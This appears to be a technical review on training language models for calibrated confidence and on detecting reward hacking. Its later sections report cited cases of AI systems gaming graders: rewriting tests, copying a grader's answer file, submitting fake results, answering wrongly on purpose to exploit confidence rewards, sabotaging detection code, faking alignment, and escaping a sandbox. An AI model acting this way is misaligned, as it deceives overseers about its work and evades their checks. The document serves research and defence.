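| Reported confidence | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
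|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Reporting 100% gives the better score seven times out of ten, but the other three times cost more than the model gained.

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

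c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance of being right earns p − p(1 − p) on average, which is p². A deliberate mistake earns at most 0, while an honest answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49.

The theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by reporting the true chance that the answer is right. When it reports confidence this way, the answer most likely to be right earns the most. The theorem also holds for other proper scoring rules, as long as their penalties are bounded. It fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reported with 30% confidence, earns −0.31 on average. The model does better to answer wrongly on purpose and report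 almost no confidence, which earns close to 0.

### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR by training Qwen2.5-7B with each method and asking both models to state their confidence. In the first experiment, they trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one relevant passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the models often lacked the information they needed. In the second experiment, they trained on mathematics.

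| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

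On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 1.00, so it was reporting close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it on the other datasets, compared with RLVR.

The RLCR model was also instructed to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The same instructions only reduced the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

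A builder can also keep the reward unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. This can't reduce the first model's accuracy. In the mathematics experiment, the second model matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, this approach takes more compute because the builder has to train and run two large models, and the second model's ECE was somewhat higher than RLCR's on unfamiliar datasets. It may still be the safer choice for a product with a narrow range of tasks.

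### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward makes the two goals conflict. Suppose half of a model's attempts report 95% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half report 65% and are right 40% of the time. The average confidence is 80% and the accuracy is 50%. Making the first kind of attempt more common raises both figures, and making the second kind more common lowers both, so neither change raises accuracy while lowering confidence.

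They prove that the two goals conflict in this way whenever a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its correct attempts than in its wrong ones. The proof treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target, so it leaves out how improving accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also describes the direction of an update, which doesn't determine where training ends. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the best possible policy is both calibrated and as accurate as it can be. A model can also change the confidence it reports without changing its answer.

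Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), uses this last point. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The advantage for tokens before the marker depends only on whether the answer is right, while the advantage for tokens after it depends only on how close the stated confidence is to a target that combines the accuracy of the whole group of attempts with the correctness of that one attempt.

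If two of eight attempts are right, the group's accuracy is 25%, which is a steadier estimate of the model's chance of success than a single right or wrong label. Averaging the group's accuracy equally with each attempt's own label (100% for right, 0% for wrong) gives a confidence target of 62.5% for a right attempt and 12.5% for a wrong one.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five test sets:

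| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was about as accurate as GRPO and much better calibrated. Its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's, so its main advantage over RLCR was 4.3 points of accuracy. How much accuracy RLCR lost relative to GRPO depends on GRPO's prompt, because GRPO's accuracy fell three points when the prompt asked for a confidence. Most of RLCR's loss came from small, hard test sets. RLCR scored 0.2 points below GRPO on the 500 problems of MATH-500, but 9.7 points (about three problems) below it on a 2024 competition with 30 problems.

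DCPO has a weakness that these averages may hide. It penalises the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and the target. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is not a proper scoring rule. In the example above, a model that can't tell which of its attempts are right minimises its average penalty by reporting 12.5%, not 25%. If six of the eight were right, it would do best by reporting 87.5%, not 75%. Squared distance would remove this incentive to exaggerate, because the model would then do best by reporting the average target, which equals the group's accuracy.

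### Changing the update instead of the reward

Two other methods work on the model's token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to state a number. Wang and colleagues propose calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), which changes how hard training pushes each right answer above each wrong one. GRPO pushes every pair equally. CAPO gives a pair the weight

1 / (1 + e^(gap/τ))

where the gap is the right answer's average log-probability per token minus the wrong answer's, and τ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight changes. If the right answer leads by 2τ, the weight is 0.12. If it trails by 2τ, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model is more confident in the wrong answer.

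CAPO also ignores right answers to which the starting model assigned a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses. It ignores wrong answers to which that model assigned a very high probability, since they may contain only a small mistake. This keeps training stable, but it could discard a correct solution of a kind the starting model rarely produced.

Wang and colleagues report that CAPO improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's calibration by up to 15% over GRPO, with equal or higher accuracy. They measured calibration by AUC, which depends only on the order of the confidence scores. CAPO is therefore suited to choosing the best of several answers or deciding which ones to send to a person, but it doesn't make a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of being correct.

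For multiple-choice decisions, Yaldiz and colleagues changed GRPO training only for the token that states the choice. Their method trains the model to give the choice a high probability when it is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality when it is wrong. ECE was 3 to 8 points lower than with GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test set. Accuracy was higher in eight of them and at most 2.7 points lower in the other four. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, implied average confidence was about 90%, compared with 98% under GRPO.

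### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested RLCR on three models. Tan and colleagues compared 13 reward functions, including RLCR's, mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows eight of the comparisons that these and the two earlier studies made between a reward for correctness alone and RLCR's combined reward:

| Study | Model and test | Correctness only | Combined reward |
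|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
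| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Accuracy was lower with the combined reward in all eight comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.4 points. The smallest differences could be due to chance, but the results as a whole suggest that the combined reward usually lowers accuracy somewhat on the kind of task used in training. Unfamiliar tasks did not show this pattern. The combined reward gave higher accuracy in four of the six comparisons that Damani and colleagues and Lee and Lee report.

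The studies disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues see no conflict between accuracy and calibration in a well-designed reward, while Ma and colleagues see one in any reward that combines them. DCPO, CAPO and Yaldiz and colleagues' method all come close to GRPO's accuracy or exceed it on average, which is evidence against a necessary trade-off, but in each case the method's inventors ran the comparison. Lee and Lee's method, which also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning, recovered most of the loss on Qwen2.5-7B but was still 2.8 points short on Llama-8B.

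This drawback may arise partly because the combined reward gives a model less incentive to solve hard problems when it accurately reports low confidence on them. A right answer earns 2q more than a wrong answer reported with the same confidence q. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. When all the attempts in a group report the same confidence, GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards, but that division can itself cause overconfidence.

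### Learning from real events

Forecasting is a natural place to train calibration because events such as whether a bill will pass next month are uncertain for everyone, whereas a mathematics problem has a fixed answer and any uncertainty about it comes only from the model. The reward can also be simpler. A forecaster states a probability for a given event without choosing an answer, so it can't give a wrong answer on purpose, and the Brier score works on its own.

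Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions had already resolved, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes, but they had to hide later news from the model. They showed it each question once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to judge what was likely. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions:

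| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model from 2024, but did not beat the market. Its calibration improved modestly, and the 95% interval for its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 to 0.082.

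The choice of algorithm also affected how extreme the forecasts were. With standard GRPO and no extra safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One response called it "improbable" that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event but gave it a probability of zero. When the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, although some responses contained gibberish. This matches the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found with artificial events and gene experiments. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes and again finds worse probabilities with largely unchanged accuracy.

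*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later found larger gains. It trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, using the logarithmic score as the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model didn't improve its calibration, so the gain came from training, not from averaging out noise.

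Another language model used later news to decide whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, which makes it hard for the policy to influence the verdict, but its mistakes still end up in the labels. The researchers also discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence, so the remaining ones may have had unusually clear outcomes.

The choice of scoring rule matters even among rules that a forecaster can't game. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a model gives a 99.9% chance to an event that doesn't happen, its penalty is about 6.9 under the logarithmic score and about 1 under the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues that such rules share the same ideal forecast, but that a model can learn different things from them when it trains on a limited number of samples.

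A model can also learn to copy market prices instead of learning to forecast, since copying can earn a good score. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) therefore hides prices during training, so the agent has to rely on research and what it already knows. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked outcomes by asking about events that haven't happened yet and giving the reward once the outcomes are known. Its agent's forecasts improved over eight days of training. But a single outcome is still a noisy training signal. If an event with a 20% chance happens, training rewards the attempts that argued most strongly for it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that this can encourage reasoning that rationalises outcomes.

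### How a model can game its confidence score

When a model chooses its own answers, a small change to the reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. For rewards that give honest confidence the best expected score, their main test is that a right answer at the lowest possible confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR's reward passes, because both earn 0. If the builder doubles the weight on the Brier score to improve calibration, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On those questions, it would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence.

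They tested this on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random. These are the accuracies by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
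| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about half its accuracy on medium and hard questions but only 15% on easy ones, as the theory predicts. Some models that gamed the reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but barely changed it on another. A builder therefore can't rule out the problem by testing on a single dataset, and should track accuracy on hard questions separately.

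A reward can pass the test and still train a model badly. One that passed, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy by 13 to 20 points on the first of these mathematics datasets. Rewards that pass can also differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Tan and colleagues ordered eight of them from those that penalize underconfidence more to those that penalize overconfidence more, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less. A builder who considers overconfidence the greater danger can choose a reward that penalizes it more.

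The penalty for wrong answers and the Brier score are closely related. Suppose the model states a confidence and is then scored at every possible threshold t. It answers whenever its confidence is higher than t, and receives Kalai and colleagues' penalty if the answer is wrong. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total reward is exactly RLCR's.

### Confidence on new tasks

RLCR's calibration on new tasks is worse than its best results suggest. Its ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets, and Lee and Lee measured 0.20 to 0.28 on tasks outside its training. When stated confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 20 points or more, users can't take a stated 90% at face value. Unfamiliar tasks may not be the only reason for the gap, because Lee and Lee also measured an ECE of 0.16 to 0.29 on mathematics, the subject RLCR had trained on. Those mathematics tests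 included hard competition problems.

Damani and colleagues used a check that a builder can run on a new task without labels. They sampled several responses to a question with only one right answer, then added up the average confidence the model gave to each different answer. The total should not exceed 100%. A model that gives "Paris" 70% in some responses and "Lyon" 60% in others must be overconfident about at least one. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though closer to 100% than the RLVR model's.

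### Calibration to a faulty grader

Every method in this section gets its labels from a grader, so the best it can teach is the chance that the grader will accept an answer. Suppose the grader accepts everything a model produces, but 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. These are the results for two levels of confidence, using RLCR's reward:

| Reported confidence | Training reward | ECE by the grader's labels | ECE by true labels |
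|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

If a grader marks all of a model's answers correct when only 80% of them are, training rewards the model for reporting 100% confidence. That confidence matches the grader's labels but overstates how often the model is right. An honest report of 80% receives a lower reward and looks underconfident when judged by those labels. A more refined scoring rule would not help, because a proper scoring rule rewards accurate predictions of the labels it receives, even if they are wrong.

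A grader that rejects right answers causes the opposite error, underconfidence. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string match, which can reject a right answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. A model trained this way can learn to report low confidence when it knows the answer but not the expected phrasing.

Random errors pull confidence towards the middle. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the grader accepts it with probability

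FPR + p × (1 − FPR − FNR)

With both rates at 10%, a perfectly trained model would report 86% when its true chance of being correct is 95%, and 14% when its true chance is 5%. A builder who knows the two rates can reverse this calculation, but only if the errors are random.

An exploitable error in the grader does more damage, because training raises the share of answers the grader accepts without raising the share that are correct. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted near misses, Qwen ended up solving only 69% of new problems, but a confidence reward based on the same grader would have pushed its stated confidence towards 100%.

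## Detecting reward hacking and testing how far it spreads

Training reward can rise whether a model is mastering the task or exploiting the grader, so a builder has to look for other signs of hacking. If the model has learned to hack, the builder also has to test whether it hacks only in that environment or has picked up a broader habit.

### Signs during training

The most direct sign is a growing gap between the training reward and an estimate of the true reward. To measure it, the builder saves a sample of rollouts at regular intervals and scores them again with a slower, more careful grader. The pass rates might look like this:

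| Training step | Training grader | Careful grader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| 300 | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

The gap at the start may only mean that the careful grader is stricter. But by step 300, the training pass rate has risen by 45 points and the careful grader's pass rate by only 10, so most of the apparent progress is false. The gap doesn't measure how much harm this does elsewhere. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward but barely affected performance on new tasks.

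The careful grader should also make different mistakes from the training grader. A second language model may make the same ones, because language model judges tend to fail on the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

Another sign of reward hacking is that rollouts converge on one form. Training makes rollouts more alike even when the grader is sound, so the builder has to look at what they have in common. It is probably harmless if mathematics answers all begin by defining the variables, but not if they are all empty. In the runs where a language model judge accepted empty answers, the policy settled on them within about 170 steps.

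A model that relies on a grader's weakness may also lose reward when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy with a reward model that scored each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the reward it had gained in training disappeared, so much of the gain had apparently come from style.

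Models sometimes carry a habit into tasks where it makes no sense. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, during training, began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt didn't. It had also learned to add too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. OpenAI's alignment research blog reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. Such reasoning is a good reason to investigate further, but a model can think about its grader and still do the task as intended.

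Builders still need to read rollouts. If 1% of them contain a hack, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. High-scoring rollouts on the hardest tasks are a good place to start, because models have the most to gain from a shortcut on those tasks.

### A hack that disappears and comes back

Rewriting the tests is one of the easiest hacks to recognise, but a builder can still miss it by looking at the wrong time. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt told them to. Both models went through the same three stages, with all five random seeds:

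1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests. The new tests still checked the program's output, and the model's own programs failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting tests. They now replaced the checks with print statements that couldn't fail, and this soon became the dominant strategy.

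Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and could solve only 1.2% of problems without hacking. A builder who inspected the run at step 20 could have concluded that the model had stopped hacking.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and did return to it. They then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. It is therefore risky to give a model problems that are too hard for it when it can also change the grader.

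In another study of test overwriting that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the model learned the hack in only two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone. If a quarter of runs produce the hack, a set of three runs will show no sign of it 42% of the time.

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of hacking in the models' internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming. The two sentences in each pair differed only in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in internal activity across 60 of the pairs and used the result to score how strongly any rollout resembled a shortcut. A rollout with a hack scored higher than one without a hack 97% of the time. Scores for unrelated features such as formality did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. Checking whether the test file has changed would be a simpler way to detect this hack.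 The method would be more useful for hacks that leave no such trace, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Correct labels without the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a hack that doesn't tamper with the grader and is much harder to notice. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that tells them apart, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the grader checks whether the model's rule labels every train correctly instead of comparing it with a reference answer.

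Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The answer "train 0 goes east" produces the right labels for both, but it doesn't predict where train 2 will go. Some models submitted lists of eastbound trains like this. Others wrote the list as a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several named cars, each belonging to a particular train. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible attempt at concealment. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the models put their list into that format.

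To detect the shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and kept everything else the same, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They graded the same answer with both sets of names, so a difference can't come from the model having worse luck on a second attempt. The table shows results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the original grader would have reported.

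| Model | Found a real rule | Used a shortcut | Passes the original grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original grader would have ranked GPT-5 nano, which found almost no rules, well above GPT-5. Altogether, the models took about 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and nearly 460 on the ten harder ones. More reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to find more real rules and take more shortcuts.

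None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR took a shortcut. But two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR took none either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence about what causes the shortcuts. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original grader and one with a grader that renamed the trains. For the copy trained with the original grader, scores from the two graders rose together until about step 250. Then the training reward kept rising while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

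Each condition had just one run, but the two runs differed only in the grader. This is the clearest example here of a subtly wrong habit, because the model labels every training example correctly and the problem appears only with a new or renamed train.

### Small games with a hidden score

In most environments, the builder can only estimate the true reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used games where they could calculate it exactly. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test games from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Some of the games give the agent an observed reward and have a separate hidden score that reflects what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward.

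In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. In another game, a shortcut costs points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score penalises it either way. The largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

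Completing laps would have earned the Boat Race agent a training reward of about 50, more than it got from the strategy it learned. The models never tried completing laps during training, so GRPO couldn't reinforce it. Çağatan and Zhao tried assigning credit to individual steps, telling the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding more varied output. None of these fixed the problem.

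The prompts didn't include the goal, which may explain part of the gap. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without further training, though this was still well below the maximum.

A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent accepts being shut down, one model scored near the maximum because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect. And bad behaviour isn't always reward hacking. In a game where the agent loses a point with every step, the smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the game early. The observed and true rewards were identical in that game, so the models had learned badly without exploiting a grading error.

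### What two related models can show about cause

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on longer jobs, such as searching logs and reconstructing damaged files. Each job had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. One job was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. Another job was to train and evaluate a machine learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up scores.

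The table gives the share of runs that contained a hack, for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. The difference in hacking must come from this later training, but we can't tell from the comparison which part of it was responsible. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to hack, but R1-Zero also missed the supervised training that shows a model how people normally do a job, which could explain some of the gap. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason.

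Other companies' models fit the same pattern. OpenAI's reasoning models all hacked more than GPT-4o did. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained partly with reinforcement learning and didn't hack at all on the standard tasks, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a visible habit of hacking.

The overall gap between the DeepSeek models is too large to be due to chance. Thaman also reports higher rates for R1-Zero in each of the four task families, but those figures are less reliable. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single hack would be 1.7% of steps, yet some reported rates are as low as 0.4%.

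The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models hacked more often on them. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, hacking rose sharply at a length of five, the shortest chain in which the agent had to produce a result it couldn't check itself. A builder who tests a model only on easy tasks will therefore probably underestimate how often it hacks on hard ones.

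Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. A monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the other 28%.

### Whether hacking leads to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to hack one environment may have learned a trick that works only there. Or it may have learned to look for weaknesses in any grader, or to behave badly in situations unrelated to grading.

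MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found the last of these in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model and taught it about possible hacks, either by training it on invented documents or by describing the hacks in a prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments they knew to be hackable, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. In one hack, the program exited early in a way that made the test software report success.

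When the model learned to hack, its scores on the researchers' tests of misaligned behaviour rose sharply, although no reward had encouraged the behaviour they tested for. The model pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, so testing it only in conversation could have missed the problem. Thaman notes that the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some evaluations and under some conditions.

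Taylor and colleagues found a similar spread without reinforcement learning in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of gaming a scoring rule in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then gamed new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advice to poison a husband. Because the models learned from finished examples of hacking, the experiment doesn't show that a model will change in the same way when it discovers a hack through reward.

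Later studies found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced Anthropic's result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Models that learned about hacks from a prompt gave the most extreme examples of misalignment, but some models that learned about them from documents were misaligned more often overall. In one version of the training, which added a penalty, the model hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment.

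Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack, and they also hacked in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both models sought reward more than before training, but neither developed the egregious misalignment reported in the earlier work.

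### Whether a trained character prevents hacking

Developers often train a model to follow written principles, which might protect it from learning bad habits later. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained it on invented documents, example answers and rewards from a judge, all based on a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then trained both the original model and the character-trained versions in hackable coding environments.

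The study measured hacking with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of each training step didn't reduce hacking in the coding tasks, even though some of these questions were about not gaming a metric.

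The rule did have some effect on tasks less like the training. Khursheed and colleagues also tested the models on prompts from Taylor's dataset, such as a request for a thank-you note scored on phrases like "grateful". Even after training on hackable environments, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model did.

But in one set of coding tasks, three monitoring models, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest runs, detected a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks. The character-trained models seemed to hack mostly in tasks where hacks are hard for monitors to recognise.

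In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The character-trained models learned to comply more slowly than the original model, but after 120 steps they complied about as often. 92% of their harmful answers began with an argument that the models' rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. One such argument was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon".

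Egregious misalignment stayed near zero after both kinds of training. Harmful actions in a test of agents rose slightly after the models learned to hack. Lying rose in one character-trained model, but it also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that the researchers hadn't made hackable, so hacking may not have caused the increase. The study covers one small model, and every coding environment in the hacking experiment was hackable, which would be unusual in a real training run.

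### What decides whether hacking stays local

Anthropic has reported a much stronger effect in a larger model. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments that other models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The model before this training and the public models that Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree.

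This result is easier to reconcile with the null results if we distinguish pursuing a score from general malice. In nearly all of these studies, models that learned to hack also pursued scores in new tasks, but only some of the studies found general malice. Anthropic describes its model as strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to succeed at a task. Such a model may seem harmless in a conversation with no score, then cause damage in a task where a harmful action is the easiest way to succeed.

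The starting model probably matters too. The null results come mainly from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post notes that the UK team also saw little misalignment in gpt-oss. What a model has learned about hacking may also matter, since instructions that permit hacking during training have reduced the wider misbehaviour. A model doesn't seem to need teaching about hacks beforehand for hacking to spread, because Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked in new environments after reinforcement learning alone. No study has varied all these factors one at a time, so a builder can't yet predict from the environment alone how far a hack will spread.

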